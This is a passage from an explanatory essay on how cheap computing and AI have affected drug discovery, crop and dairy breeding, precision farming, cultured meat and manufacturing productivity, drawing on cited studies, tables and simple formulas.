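Scannell and Bosley hypothesize that predictive validity could fall even as biology advances because diseases with good tests get good treatments, and research then shifts to diseases without good tests. Bacteria in a dish are a good guide to whether an antibiotic will kill the same bacteria in a patient, and companies used such tests to find many antibiotics decades ago. Mice engineered to develop plaques in their brains have been a bad guide to whether a drug helps people with Alzheimer's disease, but researchers still use them because they have nothing better.

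I find no direct measurement of whether ρ fell, and there may never be one, because someone would have to give large numbers of compounds to people, including the bad ones. The model shows that a small fall in ρ would have been enough to cancel huge gains in speed, but not that ρ actually fell. The explanation has some indirect support, since approvals picked up from about 2012, and Scannell and Bosley credit better tests for particular cancers and for rare diseases with a simple genetic cause.

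### Scanners and sequencing

Eroom's law counts only drugs, so it leaves out some of the largest medical gains from computing. An X-ray beam that crosses the head shows the total density along its path. A CT scanner sends beams through from many angles, and a computer works out the density at each point from those totals. The first scanner for patients, which Godfrey Hounsfield built for a London hospital in 1971, made pictures of 80 by 80 points, so its computer had to solve for 6,400 unknowns. A modern scanner typically solves for 262,144 in each slice and can cover a whole chest in seconds. Surgeons once had to cut a patient open to look for a tumour or a bleed, but now they can look at a scan first.

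Sequencing a human genome cost about $100 million in 2001 and about $500 in 2022, according to the US National Human Genome Research Institute. Better chemistry and optics account for much of the fall in price, but sequencing also depends on computers. Most machines read DNA in short fragments, and a computer works out where each one belongs among three billion letters, which nobody could do by hand.

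Cheap sequencing has helped drug developers in the way Scannell and Bosley's model would suggest. If people born with a weak version of a gene rarely get a disease, a drug that blocks that gene's protein has a better than usual chance of preventing it. This evidence comes from people rather than mice. Minikel, Painter and colleagues found in 2024 that drugs with this kind of genetic support were 2.6 times as likely as others to get from phase 1 to approval. But finding such links takes DNA and medical records from hundreds of thousands of volunteers, as well as computing.

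### AlphaFold in biology and in medicine

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which drove the jump in protein prediction described earlier, has changed how biologists work. Determining the shape of one protein in a laboratory could take months or years. Since 2022, anyone has had free access to predicted shapes for more than 200 million proteins. Biologists use these predictions to interpret blurry images from electron microscopes, to guess what an unfamiliar protein does, and to choose which experiment to run next. Two of AlphaFold's developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

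No drug discovered using AlphaFold has been approved yet. This is weak evidence against AlphaFold's usefulness, because a project that began in 2021 would reach approval around 2034 on the timetable in the Lilly table. A better reason to expect a modest effect is that AlphaFold helps mainly with the first few stages in that table. In 2023 a group led by the biotechnology company Insilico Medicine reported using a structure predicted by AlphaFold to search for a compound against a liver cancer target whose structure nobody had measured. Within 30 days, and after making only seven compounds, they found one that bound weakly to the target. A second round produced a stronger one.

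The predicted shape helped researchers find a molecule that binds to the protein, but it couldn't show whether blocking the protein would help someone with liver cancer. Most drugs fail in phase 2 because they don't help patients.

### The record of AI-designed drugs

As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026). Enough of these drugs have entered trials to give a rough idea of how well they perform.

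In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues (2024) found that 21 of 24 molecules succeeded in phase 1, compared with a historical average of about half, and four of ten succeeded in phase 2. ProMarket describes that 40 percent as the industry's ordinary rate, while the market research firm PitchBook, as quoted in BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*, puts the current average at 29 percent. Ten trials are too few to show whether 40 percent is better than usual, because four successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 12 to 74 percent.

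The phase 1 result is more convincing, and it makes sense because phase 1 mostly tests whether a molecule is safe and behaves well in the body. That depends on chemistry that programs can learn from thousands of earlier compounds, whereas phase 2 tests whether the theory of the disease is right.

The most closely watched case is rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. The disease scars the lungs, and patients typically survive two to four years after diagnosis. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2025) reports that it took about 18 months to get from the target to a drug candidate. Insilico Medicine (2026) puts the usual time at two and a half to four years.

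*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes the phase 2 trial, which randomly assigned 71 patients in China to one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew which treatment each patient was getting. The trial mainly tested safety. Side effects and other medical problems were about equally common in every group. Serious ones affected 7 of the 18 patients on the highest dose and 3 of the 17 on placebo, according to AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* (2025), though the investigators linked few of them to the treatment.

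The trial also measured how much air patients could breathe out after a deep breath. This rose by an average of 98 ml on the highest dose and fell by 20 ml on placebo. According to the review *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI*, a change of about 80 ml is enough to matter to patients. But the groups were tiny. The 95 percent range for the 119 ml difference, calculated from the published margins of error, runs from just below zero to nearly 250 ml, so the drug might have a large effect or none.

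A standard formula shows how many patients it would take to find out. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, each group needs about

n = 16 × (s / d)²

patients, where *s* is how much results vary from patient to patient and *d* is the difference the drug makes. In this trial *s* was around 180 ml. A true difference of 120 ml would need 36 patients per group, twice as many as the trial had, and a difference of 60 ml would need 144.

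Insilico Medicine plans to enrol 320 patients at 47 centres in China for its phase 3 trial, according to GeneOnline, and treat them for 52 weeks. The company announced the first dose in September 2026, so even the first patient won't finish until September 2027. By then, human testing of the drug will have taken nearly six years, about four times as long as finding it.

Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda, is closer to approval. Chemists at Nimbus Therapeutics designed it with software from Schrödinger that calculates how tightly a molecule will bind to a protein. People disagree about whether to call it an AI drug, since much of that software simulates physics. In June 2026 zasocitinib beat Bristol Myers Squibb's rival pill Sotyktu (deucravacitinib) in a direct comparison, as Gardner (2026) reported in *Takeda's $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers' Sotyktu in head-to-head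 test*. After 16 weeks, 36.5 percent of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, against 13.9 percent on Sotyktu. In *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data*, Stein Gold (2026), who led the trial, attributes the gap to how selectively and for how long zasocitinib blocks its target. The FDA should decide in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

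Sotyktu blocks the same protein, TYK2, and trials of it had already shown that doing so helps people with psoriasis. The designers of zasocitinib could therefore concentrate on making a better molecule, a problem computers are good at. With rentosertib, Insilico is trying a new target as well as a new molecule, and only trials in patients can show whether it chose the right target.

AI has sped up drug discovery much less than it has sped up mathematics, as Hall (2026) reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. A computer can check a proof against formal rules, but someone has to make a protein and test it in a living system. James Zou, a Stanford data scientist who builds automated laboratories, told Hall that these laboratories are mostly limited to some chemistry experiments, and that animal experiments are much harder to automate.

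### Would faster trials help more than better candidates?

Ruxandra Teslo, who writes about clinical trial policy, argues that trials and regulation will constrain medicine more than ever in the age of AI. She doubts that the billions going into faster laboratory research will relieve this. By her figures, trials take about seven years and cost more than a billion dollars per drug. Adaptimmune, one of her examples, brought two treatments for rare cancers to market and is struggling to survive because of what they cost to develop. In another example, doctors treated a baby, KJ, with a gene-editing therapy made for that one child. They know how to treat other children in the same way, but manufacturing costs, which regulation pushes up, hinder them.

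She also cites Eroom's law, which supports her claim that much better tools weren't enough to make drugs cheaper to develop. But it doesn't show that trials or regulators were the reason, as she argues, and Scannell and Bosley attribute much of the decline in research productivity to poor laboratory tests.

Her evidence on speed is better. Economists have found that shorter trials attract investment. For example, companies run more trials for late-stage cancers, where they can tell from patients' survival within months whether a drug works, than for early-stage ones. Teslo also points to China. More than half of large Western drug companies' licensing deals are now with Chinese biotechnology companies, up from none a decade ago. Chinese companies can often start small trials in patients sooner than American companies can. But they also have lower costs and many more trained scientists than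 they used to, so faster trials probably explain only part of the increase in deals.

One reply to Teslo is that better candidates fail less often, so applying more intelligence before trials can reduce the number of trials needed. The Lilly table gives a rough estimate of the savings. If 85 percent of candidates passed phase 1 and 40 percent passed phase 2, as in the early record of AI-designed drugs, the direct cost of an approved drug would fall from $873 million to about $660 million. If every candidate passed every stage, the company would pay for each stage only once per approved drug, and the cost would fall to $264 million.

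So Teslo is wrong if she means that intelligence can't do much about the cost of trials, because a 70 percent saving would be very large. But trials would still account for more than three quarters of the remaining $264 million, and the saving would reverse fewer than two of the nearly seven halvings in Eroom's law. Computers might save some time at the start, but the 13.5 years would otherwise barely change.

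More effective drugs could also make trials smaller. By the formula above, a drug with twice the effect needs a quarter as many patients to prove it works. But trials must still be large enough to detect rare side effects. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects 1 patient in 1,000, a company has to treat about 3,000 people, however well the drug is designed.

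The two positions also depend on each other. An AI system that predicts which drugs will work has to learn from what happened to earlier patients, and as Teslo points out, that information comes from trials. Quicker and cheaper small trials would therefore improve the predictions as well as speed up development.

People can remove much of the delay when they want to, as they did with Covid vaccines. Moderna and US government scientists drew on years of work on related viruses to settle on their vaccine's design in January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. The FDA authorised the vaccine eleven months later, after a trial with 30,000 volunteers. Governments had paid in advance, so Moderna could prepare each phase and start manufacturing before the previous phase's results were in. The virus was also spreading so quickly that, within a few months, enough people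 in the placebo group had fallen ill to show that the vaccine worked. Funders could pay for the same overlap between phases for an Alzheimer's drug, but patients would still take a year or more to decline enough for doctors to see a difference between the drug and placebo groups.

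## What has cheap computing changed in farming and food?

Dairy breeders, like drug developers, used to wait years for results. Bulls give no milk, so it took about five years for a bull's daughters to show whether he was worth breeding from. Since 2009, American breeders have predicted a bull's value from his DNA while he is still a calf, and their cattle now improve about twice as fast. Crops have not begun to improve faster in the same way. Average American corn yields have risen by about 1.9 bushels an acre each year since the mid-1950s.

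### Seventy years on a straight line

American farmers harvested more corn, wheat and soybeans per acre in 2025 than in any earlier year, according to *Crop Production Historical Track Records* (2026) from the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) National Agricultural Statistics Service. The table shows those records in tonnes per hectare alongside the USDA's figures for 1950. The world averages come from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), whose series starts in 1961.

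| Crop | Earlier yield (t/ha) | Later yield (t/ha) | Average growth per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US corn | 2.4 (1950) | 11.7 (2025) | 2.1% |
| US wheat | 1.1 (1950) | 3.6 (2025) | 1.6% |
| US soybeans | 1.5 (1950) | 3.6 (2025) | 1.2% |
| World corn | 1.9 (1961) | 5.7 (2022) | 1.8% |
| World wheat | 1.1 (1961) | 3.7 (2022) | 2.0% |
| World rice | 1.9 (1961) | 4.7 (2022) | 1.5% |

The percentage growth behind these averages has fallen steadily. In the mid-1950s American cornfields yielded about 45 bushels an acre, so a yearly gain of 1.9 bushels was about 4 percent. In 2025 they yielded 186.5 bushels, so the same gain is 1 percent. Smil's figure of 2 percent a year in IEEE Spectrum averages the fast early decades with the slow recent ones. World crop yields, measured in calories, have also risen in a nearly straight line since the 1960s.

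Nielsen (2023), in *Historical Corn Grain Yields in the U.S.*, finds only two lasting changes in the trend of American corn yields since 1866, and both began before computing was cheap. For seventy years yields stayed around 26 bushels per acre. In the late 1930s farmers began to buy hybrid seed, which companies make by crossing inbred lines, and yields rose by 0.8 bushels per acre each year. That rate more than doubled in the mid-1950s as farmers adopted nitrogen fertiliser, pesticides and more machinery, and breeders kept improving the hybrids.

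Corn with added genes for resistance to insects and weedkillers, which companies began selling in 1996, did not bring the third change that many people expected. Some in the seed industry promised nearly 300 bushels by 2030, and early yields seemed to support them. Purdue Extension's *Grain Yield Trend Lines* shows that yields rose 2.7 bushels a year from 1996 to 2005, but the rate over the whole period from 1996 to 2022 was 1.9 again. Nielsen's explanation is that the added genes protect a plant's yield from pests and weeds without raising what it could produce in good conditions.

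Computers may have contributed to the steady rise in corn yields, even though yields haven't risen any faster. Butzen and Smith, in *Corn Yield Gains Due to Genetic and Management Improvements*, report on trials in which the seed company Pioneer compared old and new hybrids, and they credit genetics with 70 to 75 percent of the gain in yield. Breeders now use computers to plan and analyse their work. Without them, growth in yields might have slowed, particularly as each extra bushel has taken more and more research.

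### Reading a bull's value from his DNA

Dairy cattle were improving quickly before anyone read their DNA. Milk yield per cow in US Holsteins, the main American dairy breed, rose 79 percent between 1964 and 2004, or about 1.5 percent a year. *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* describes a University of Minnesota herd that researchers bred without selection from 1964 and kept under the same conditions as a selected herd. The unselected herd's yields didn't rise, so breeding must have caused most of the increase in the selected herd.

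Breeders used to judge bulls by their daughters, a method called progeny testing. Hoard's Dairyman's *Generation intervals in the age of genomics* sets out the timetable. A bull needs a year to mature, and his first daughters are born about a year later. They take two years to grow up and have calves, and another year to give enough milk for a reliable estimate. Only then could breeders use the best bulls to father the next generation of bulls.

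Genomic selection replaces most of that wait with a statistical prediction. A marker is a position in the DNA where some animals have one letter and others have another. Laboratories read tens of thousands of markers from a tissue sample on a small chip, and a computer adds up their estimated effects:

predicted merit = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃ + …

Here *x* is the number of copies of a particular letter that the animal carries at a marker (0, 1 or 2), and *b* is the effect of one copy on, say, milk yield. Most markers have no effect themselves but are useful because they sit near genes that do, and a calf usually inherits the two together.

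Statisticians estimate each marker's effect from animals with both DNA readings and performance records. At first there were far more markers than bulls with good records, which meant that many sets of effects would have fitted the data equally well. The usual remedy is to assume that most effects are tiny and let an estimate move far from zero only if the data strongly support it. According to *Genomic selection in United States dairy cattle* (Wiggans and Carrillo, 2022), the American system uses 78,964 markers and combines their summed effects with older kinds of evidence, such as relatives' records.

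A pedigree predicts the same merit for two full brothers because they have the same ancestors. The markers can distinguish between the brothers because they show which half of each parent's DNA each one inherited.

### Younger parents or better ones?

*Changes in genetic selection differentials and generation intervals* (García-Ruiz, Cole and colleagues, 2016) covers the first seven years of genomic selection in US Holsteins. The average age at which bulls fathered the next generation of bulls fell from about 7 years to less than 2.5. Yearly genetic gain rose by 50 to 100 percent for milk, fat and protein yields. Yearly gain for fertility, lifespan and udder health, which depend only slightly on genes and had barely been improving, became three to four times as large.

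The breeder's equation shows where such gains come from:

gain per year = (i × r × σ) / L.

The intensity *i* is how many standard deviations above average the chosen parents score. The correlation between predicted and true merit is *r*, and σ is the genetic spread among the animals. The product of these three terms is how far the parents' true merit exceeds the average. *L* is the generation interval, the parents' average age when their offspring are born. Halving *L* doubles the yearly gain if the numerator stays the same.

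*Impact of Genomic Selection on Genetic Gain of Net Merit* (Ruiz-López, García-Ruiz and colleagues, 2018) reports figures for net merit, an index that estimates an animal's expected lifetime profit from its genes for milk, health, fertility and other traits. Breeders choose four kinds of parent separately, so the yearly gain is the sum of the parents' advantages divided by the sum of their ages.

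| Holstein parents | Advantage, 2006–10 | Advantage, 2011–16 | Age, 2006–10 | Age, 2011–16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fathers of bulls | $370 | $521 | 6.6 years | 3.1 years |
| Fathers of cows | $256 | $387 | 6.7 years | 5.3 years |
| Mothers of bulls | $192 | $350 | 4.0 years | 3.0 years |
| Mothers of cows | $27 | $32 | 3.7 years | 3.5 years |
| Total | $845 | $1,290 | 21.0 years | 14.9 years |

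The gain rose from $40 a year (845 / 21.0) to $87 (1,290 / 14.9). The paper's summary gives a more than tenfold increase, but that figure describes how fast the yearly gain was growing. Younger parents account for a factor of 1.41 and better parents for 1.53. Wiggans and Carrillo report almost the same rise for marketed bulls and attribute it mainly to shorter generations, but for this index the choice of better parents mattered slightly more. Part of the improvement in parents might have happened anyway, since the total advantage had already risen from $576 in 2001–05, mostly before genomic selection began.

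Shorter generations explain most of the gain in milk yield, because García-Ruiz and colleagues found that the parents' advantage in yield hardly changed. Doublet, Croiseau and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of genomic selection on genetic diversity and genetic gain*, found that the generation interval of French Holsteins halved while their yearly gain rose by only a third. Each generation therefore improved less than before, probably because a prediction from DNA is less accurate than a record of many daughters, so the faster yearly gain came from the shorter interval.

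In *Changes in Genetic Trends and Herd Statistics for Dairy Cattle*, Guinan (2021) objects that the four-parent calculation assumes a closed population, but most farms buy semen from elite herds. Guinan instead tracked the average merit of animals born each year and still found much faster improvement after 2009, so the result doesn't depend on that assumption.

### What faster breeding is worth

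Doubling the rate of genetic gain has only a modest effect on the cost of milk. Cole calculates in *How genomics transformed intensive dairy genetic improvement* that a herd with a net merit $447 higher than another's produces milk about 5 percent more cheaply. The net merit of bulls has recently risen by $85 a year, and at that rate breeders need a little over five years to gain $447. Genetic improvement therefore lowers the cost of milk by about 1 percent a year, compared with about half a percent at the earlier rate of $40.

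Breeders can't repeat the largest time saving. Cole reports that generation intervals are now close to the biological minimum, and that shortening them much further would take advanced laboratory methods, such as breeding from cells in a dish. Shorter generations also make inbreeding accumulate faster. By Guinan's figures, genomic inbreeding reached 12.6 percent in Holstein bulls born in 2017. Misztal and Lourenco's *Positive and Negative Impacts of Genomic Selection* lists informal industry reports of more calf deaths and greater sensitivity to heat, though nobody has shown that genomic selection caused these problems.

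Computing was also only one of the things needed. Cole stresses that the industry already had decades of milk records, stored semen from old bulls and widespread artificial insemination, which lets one good bull father thousands of calves. The US database now holds more than 10 million DNA readings. Farmers must keep measuring cows, because the link between a marker and its neighbouring gene weakens as DNA reshuffles in each generation. As with AI weather forecasts, the measurements remain expensive even though the calculation has become cheap.

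### Why a cornfield is harder to predict

Plant breeders also use genomic prediction, but it can save them less time than it saves dairy breeders, because they can already grow two or three generations of corn in a year by using winter fields in places like Hawaii. They also had to change more of how they worked to adopt it. *A Comparison of the Adoption of Genomic Selection Across Different Breeding Institutions* points out that dairy breeders had ranked bulls by estimated merit for decades, so the new predictions fitted easily into their work.

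What takes years in corn breeding is finding out whether a promising hybrid yields more on farms. A dry summer can favour one hybrid and a wet one its rival. Suppose that a hybrid's advantage varies by *S* bushels from season to season and by *F* bushels from field to field. After *n* seasons in *m* fields, the error in its measured advantage is about

√(S² / n + F² / (n × m)).

If *S* is 6 and *F* is 12, one season in 36 fields leaves an error of 6.3 bushels. Using a hundred times as many fields reduces it only to 6.0, while testing for four seasons in the original 36 fields reduces it to 3.2. Trials in different regions help somewhat, because they sample different weather in the same year. But breeders are looking for gains of a couple of bushels, so they still need several seasons of trials, and faster computers can't shorten a season.

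Newer AI methods haven't yet changed breeding much. In 2020 Rostam Abdollahi-Arpanahi and colleagues tried to predict the fertility of about 11,800 Holstein bulls from their genetic markers, and neural networks did worse than the standard statistical methods. In 2025 a group led from Cornell University published PlantCaduceus, an AI model trained on the genomes of 16 flowering plants. It identifies mutations that are probably harmful, even in species for which researchers have few measurements. This could help breeders decide which mutations to remove, but only field trials can show how much that would raise yields.

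### How much sunlight could a crop use?

Crops are still well below their physical limit. In 2008 Xin-Guang Zhu, Stephen Long and Donald Ort calculated the largest share of the sun's energy that a plant could store. About half of sunlight has wavelengths that leaves can't use, and leaves reflect or let through another 5 percent. Most of the rest turns into heat as the plant captures light and builds sugar. After the plant burns some of that sugar to stay alive, at most 6 percent of the original energy remains in plants like corn and 4.6 percent in plants like wheat and rice. Plants like wheat and rice lose more because the enzyme that captures carbon dioxide sometimes captures oxygen instead.

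A hectare in the American Corn Belt receives roughly 30,000 gigajoules of sunlight between May and September. The grain from an average hectare in 2025 contained about 180 gigajoules, or 0.6 percent of that energy. Including the stalks and leaves, the crop stored a little over 1 percent, about a fifth of the theoretical maximum. In 2023 the Virginia farmer David Hula grew 624 bushels an acre in a yield contest, more than three times the national average, so average fields yield far less than existing corn can produce with ideal care.

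Long's group has used computer models of photosynthesis to look for steps that waste light. In one of these, leaves protect themselves in full sun by shedding excess energy, but are too slow to stop when a cloud passes. The researchers altered three genes in soybeans to make them stop sooner, and in a 2020 field trial the plants yielded about a fifth more seed. In 2021 a storm flattened the plants early, and the researchers found no clear gain. The change looked useful in the model, but two summers of trials were too few to establish how much it raises yields. Merritt Khaipho-Burch and other plant scientists argued in *Nature* in 2023 that claims like this often rest on small plots in too few places and seasons.

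### Satellites in the tractor

Cheap chips have changed how farmers drive more than how much they harvest. A receiver calculates the tractor's position from satellite signals, and a computer steers. With corrections from a ground station, the tractor can stay within a few centimetres of its planned line. A driver steering a 12-metre sprayer by eye might overlap each pass by 60 cm and so treat 5 percent of the field twice.

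By 2023, 52 percent of midsize American crop farms and 70 percent of large ones used automatic steering, up from less than 10 percent in the early 2000s, according to USDA figures in Precision Farming Dealer. Farmers have been slower to adopt tools that vary the amount of seed or fertiliser within a field. The USDA Economic Research Service found that farmers used yield maps, soil maps and variable-rate equipment on only 5 to 25 percent of the land planted with winter wheat, cotton, sorghum and rice.

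Schimmelpfennig (2016), in *Farm Profits and Adoption of Precision Agriculture*, estimated how much precision agriculture tools raised corn growers' profits, using a statistical model to account for large, profitable farms adopting them first. Yield and soil mapping raised operating profit by almost 3 percent, automatic steering by 2.5 percent and variable-rate equipment by 1.1 percent. Because profit is only part of a farm's revenue, the gains in output or savings in inputs were smaller in percentage terms. The data end in 2013, and better software may have increased the benefit since then.

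One would expect adjusting fertiliser more precisely to have a small effect. Profit changes little near the best dose, because the last kilogram of fertiliser adds just enough grain to cover its cost. The loss from a wrong dose grows roughly with the square of the error. If spreading 20 percent too much costs a farmer $8 an acre, spreading 10 percent too much costs about $2. A farmer whose dose is roughly right has therefore already made most of the possible saving.

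Labour is a stronger reason to buy the equipment. By Schimmelpfennig's figures, small corn farms using any of these tools spent 60 to 70 percent less on hired workers, although they paid more to outside contractors. Large farms with mapping or automatic steering spent more on hired labour. On half of the farms with automatic steering and 77 percent of those with milking robots, farmers gave saving labour time as a reason for buying, according to USDA findings in Informa Markets' *USDA*. These percentages don't measure the hours saved.

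### Food from tanks

Cultured meat would not depend on seasons or on raising animals. Producers take cells from an animal and grow them in a tank of sugar, amino acids and growth-promoting proteins. The first cultured burger, which Mark Post presented in 2013, cost about $330,000. In 2021 the engineer David Humbird estimated that even large factories would spend at least $37 to produce a kilogram of cells, while American shops sold ground beef for about $14 a kilogram in late 2025.

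Much of that cost comes from the feed and the factory. Animal cells divide slowly, so a few bacteria can take over a tank, and keeping them out requires expensive sterile equipment. The cells' waste also limits how densely they can grow. Computers can help design cheaper growth proteins or a better mix of nutrients, but they don't remove the need for tanks, pumps and cooling.

Yaakov Nahmias and colleagues were more optimistic in a 2024 study. They projected from laboratory runs that a factory could make cultured chicken for about $14 a kilogram by filtering out waste continuously and using a much cheaper feed. Believer Meats, the company Nahmias founded, built a large plant in North Carolina but shut down in December 2025, so it never tested that projection at full scale.

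Fermentation has worked better for ingredients that people need in small amounts. Since 1990, cheesemakers have curdled milk with an enzyme made by genetically modified microbes, instead of extracting it from calves' stomachs. Bulk protein is harder to make cheaply, because microbes need about 2 kg of sugar to make 1 kg of dry cells, and roughly half of the dry cell weight is protein. With sugar at 40 cents a kilogram, the sugar alone costs $1.60 per kilogram of protein, while soybean meal usually supplies protein for less than $1. Better-designed microbes could waste less sugar, but they would still need sugar from farmed crops.

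## What has cheap computing changed in factories and materials?

Unlike farming and medicine, manufacturing doesn't have to wait for crops to grow or patients to recover, and computers can control many of its machines directly. Some factories have become much faster as a result. But American manufacturing output, excluding computers and chips, was only about 3 percent higher in 2016 than in 2000.

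### One industry's effect on the statistics

Official figures show US manufacturing output growing almost as fast as the rest of the private economy from 1979 to 2000. *Understanding the Decline of U.S. Manufacturing Employment* (Houseman, 2018) recalculates the figures without the industry that makes computers, chips and other electronics. That industry produces only about 13 percent of manufacturing's value added (sales minus the cost of materials and other purchased inputs).

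| Period | Manufacturing growth as a share of private-sector growth | The same, without the computer industry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1947–1979 | 99% | 94% |
| 1979–2000 | 97% | 45% |
| 2000–2016 | 63% | 12% |

Between 1977 and 2016, the measured output of the computer industry grew more than 190-fold, while the output of all other manufacturing grew by 45 percent. The computer figure is so large because statisticians adjust prices for quality, not because American factories made 190 times as many computers.

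To calculate real output, statisticians divide the value of sales by a price index. Suppose a factory sells 100 computers at $1,000 each, and a year later sells 100 better ones at the same price. If buyers would pay 15 percent more for the new model than for the old one, statisticians count the 100 new computers as 115 old ones. The price index falls by 13 percent and real output rises by 15 percent, although the factory has sold the same number of computers.

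Chips improved so quickly that this adjustment became very large. *Measuring Manufacturing* (Houseman, Bartik and Sturgeon, 2015) reports that the official price index for microprocessors fell 52 percent a year from 1997 to 2011. At that rate, a chipmaker with constant dollar sales more than doubles its real output every year.

The computer industry accounted for most of the growth in real manufacturing output from 1997 to 2007, despite its small share of the sector. Its output grew 22 percent a year and, with a weight of about 11.5 percent, it added roughly 2.5 percentage points to manufacturing's annual growth. The rest of manufacturing grew 1.2 percent a year and added about 1.1 points, which brings the total to the official figure of 3.6 percent.

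Houseman thinks statisticians are right to count a better computer as more output, but the total doesn't show that factories in general were thriving or automating. American factories were even losing computer assembly, as their share of the world's personal computers fell from about 12 percent in 2001 to 5 percent in 2012. Much of the growth in manufacturing came from Moore's law, which was recorded as the output of chip factories. We can learn very little from it about whether cheap computing helped anyone make steel or furniture.

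Total factor productivity (TFP) follows the same pattern. *Why Is Manufacturing Productivity Growth So Low?* (Atalay, Hortaçsu and colleagues, 2026) attributes nearly all of US manufacturing's TFP growth since 1987 to the computer industry. When that industry's TFP growth fell from 7.4 percent a year in 1997–2009 to 1.2 percent afterwards, TFP growth in manufacturing as a whole stopped.

Atalay and his co-authors argue that the official figures are too low because they miss some improvements in quality. The prices consumers pay for durable goods have risen 2.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the prices statisticians use to measure factory output and imports. If the consumer prices are more accurate, manufacturing TFP grew about 0.65 points a year faster than reported between 1997 and 2023. The comparison isn't exact, because consumer prices also include what shops and shippers charge.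 Even with the full correction, manufacturing TFP would have grown only about half a percent a year since 2009.

### Industries that spent heavily on computers

If computers make factories more productive, productivity should grow faster in industries that buy more of them. Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues tested this on 387 US manufacturing industries from 1980 to 2009 in *Return of the Solow Paradox?* (2014). The title refers to economist Robert Solow's 1987 remark that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

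They measured each industry's computer intensity as the share of its investment that went on computers, averaged over 1977 to 2007. They then estimated

log(output per worker) = industry effect + year effect + β × computer intensity,

with a separate β for each year. The industry effect removes permanent differences, such as oil refineries always having high output per worker. The year effect removes booms and recessions that affect every industry. What remains, β, shows how much more productivity has risen since 1980 in an industry that is one standard deviation more computer-intensive than another.

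Across all 387 industries, the more computer-intensive ones gained about 10 percent per decade on the others. Outside the 28 industries that make computers and electronics, the advantage peaked at a few percent in the late 1990s and had disappeared by 2009.

Spending on computers may be a poor measure of a factory's computing power, because much of that power is built into its machines. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore also used surveys from 1988 and 1993 of factories' use of 17 technologies, including computer-controlled machine tools, robots and automatic vehicles. The surveys covered 120 industries outside computer making. Output per worker rose faster where factories used more of the technologies, but only until about 1999.

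During the 1990s, the sales of technology-intensive industries fell relative to those of other industries, and their output per worker rose because their employment fell even further. The fall in sales is surprising, because if computers cut an industry's costs, it should be able to lower its prices and sell more. Unmeasured improvements in quality could explain a fall in inflation-adjusted sales, but sales also fell before adjusting for inflation.

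### A faster way to make a valve

Researchers who looked at individual factories found much clearer gains. In *How Does Information Technology Really Affect Productivity?*, Bartel, Ichniowski and Shaw (2005) studied American makers of valves, which control the flow of liquid or gas through a pipe. To make a valve, a factory cuts threads and bores holes in a piece of metal, often to within a thousandth of an inch.

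Skilled machinists once cut metal by hand. A computer numerically controlled (CNC) machine follows a program that specifies where to cut, how deep and at what angle. In the 1970s programmers wrote these programs elsewhere and fed them to the machine on punched paper tape. Newer machines contain their own computers, which operators can program at the machine. Some can also cut from five angles without anyone repositioning the metal, so one machine can replace several. One plant needed seven machines to make a typical product in 1980 and two in 2002.

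Bartel and colleagues asked 212 plants, about half of all American valve makers with more than 20 employees, how long it took to make their main product in 1997 and in 2002. Upgrading a plant's computer-controlled (CNC) machines typically cut the time to set up a batch from 5 hours to about 3.5. It also cut machining time by 4.2 minutes per valve. For a batch of 150 valves, this saved 12 of the original 55 hours, enough for the same machines to produce 28 percent more batches.

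These plants chose to upgrade, so they may have had more to gain than other plants, or better managers. But good management would probably have sped up every stage of production, whereas each technology sped up only the stage where the plant used it. Automatic inspection sensors, for example, shortened inspection but not set-up or machining.

Faster set-up also changed what the plants made. Set-up time is spread over all the valves in a batch, so a faster set-up saves the most time per valve when the batch is small.

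| Valves in the batch | Set-up time per valve, old machines | Set-up time per valve, new machines | Saving per valve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 150 | 2 minutes | 1.4 minutes | 0.6 minutes |
| 10 | 30 minutes | 21 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 1 | 5 hours | 3.5 hours | 1.5 hours |

A plant can therefore afford to make ten valves for one customer's submarine or chemical works, where it once had to make long runs of standard ones. Plants that bought new CNC machines or 3D design software were more likely to report that a smaller share of their orders came straight from the catalogue.

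Machining time is harder to reduce. A faster computer can plan a better path for the cutting tool, but managers told the researchers that "you can only cut steel so fast".

### How valves can get faster while industries shrink

Bartel and colleagues measured how long it takes to make one product, while Acemoglu and colleagues measured the sales and employment of whole industries. An industry can make each valve faster and still make fewer valves. Managers told Bartel and colleagues that standard valves were increasingly coming from low-wage countries, which was one reason American plants turned to custom work.

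Custom work is also hard to see in the usual statistics. A special valve sells for more than a standard one, but the plant may make fewer of them and spend more on design. Bartel and colleagues found no clear relationship between the plants' technology and their value added, and they suggest that these effects offset each other.

Imports can raise an industry's output per worker without better technology. Suppose an industry has two factories with 100 workers each, one producing $10 million of goods a year and the other $20 million. If imports drive the first out of business, output falls by a third and employment by half, but output per worker rises from $150,000 to $200,000. Something similar happened to American furniture makers. Houseman describes a study that found most of the large factories making wooden bedroom and dining furniture closed between 1997 and 2007. Of two very large plants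 that survived, one made furniture that customers assemble themselves, and the other imported its wooden furniture from China.

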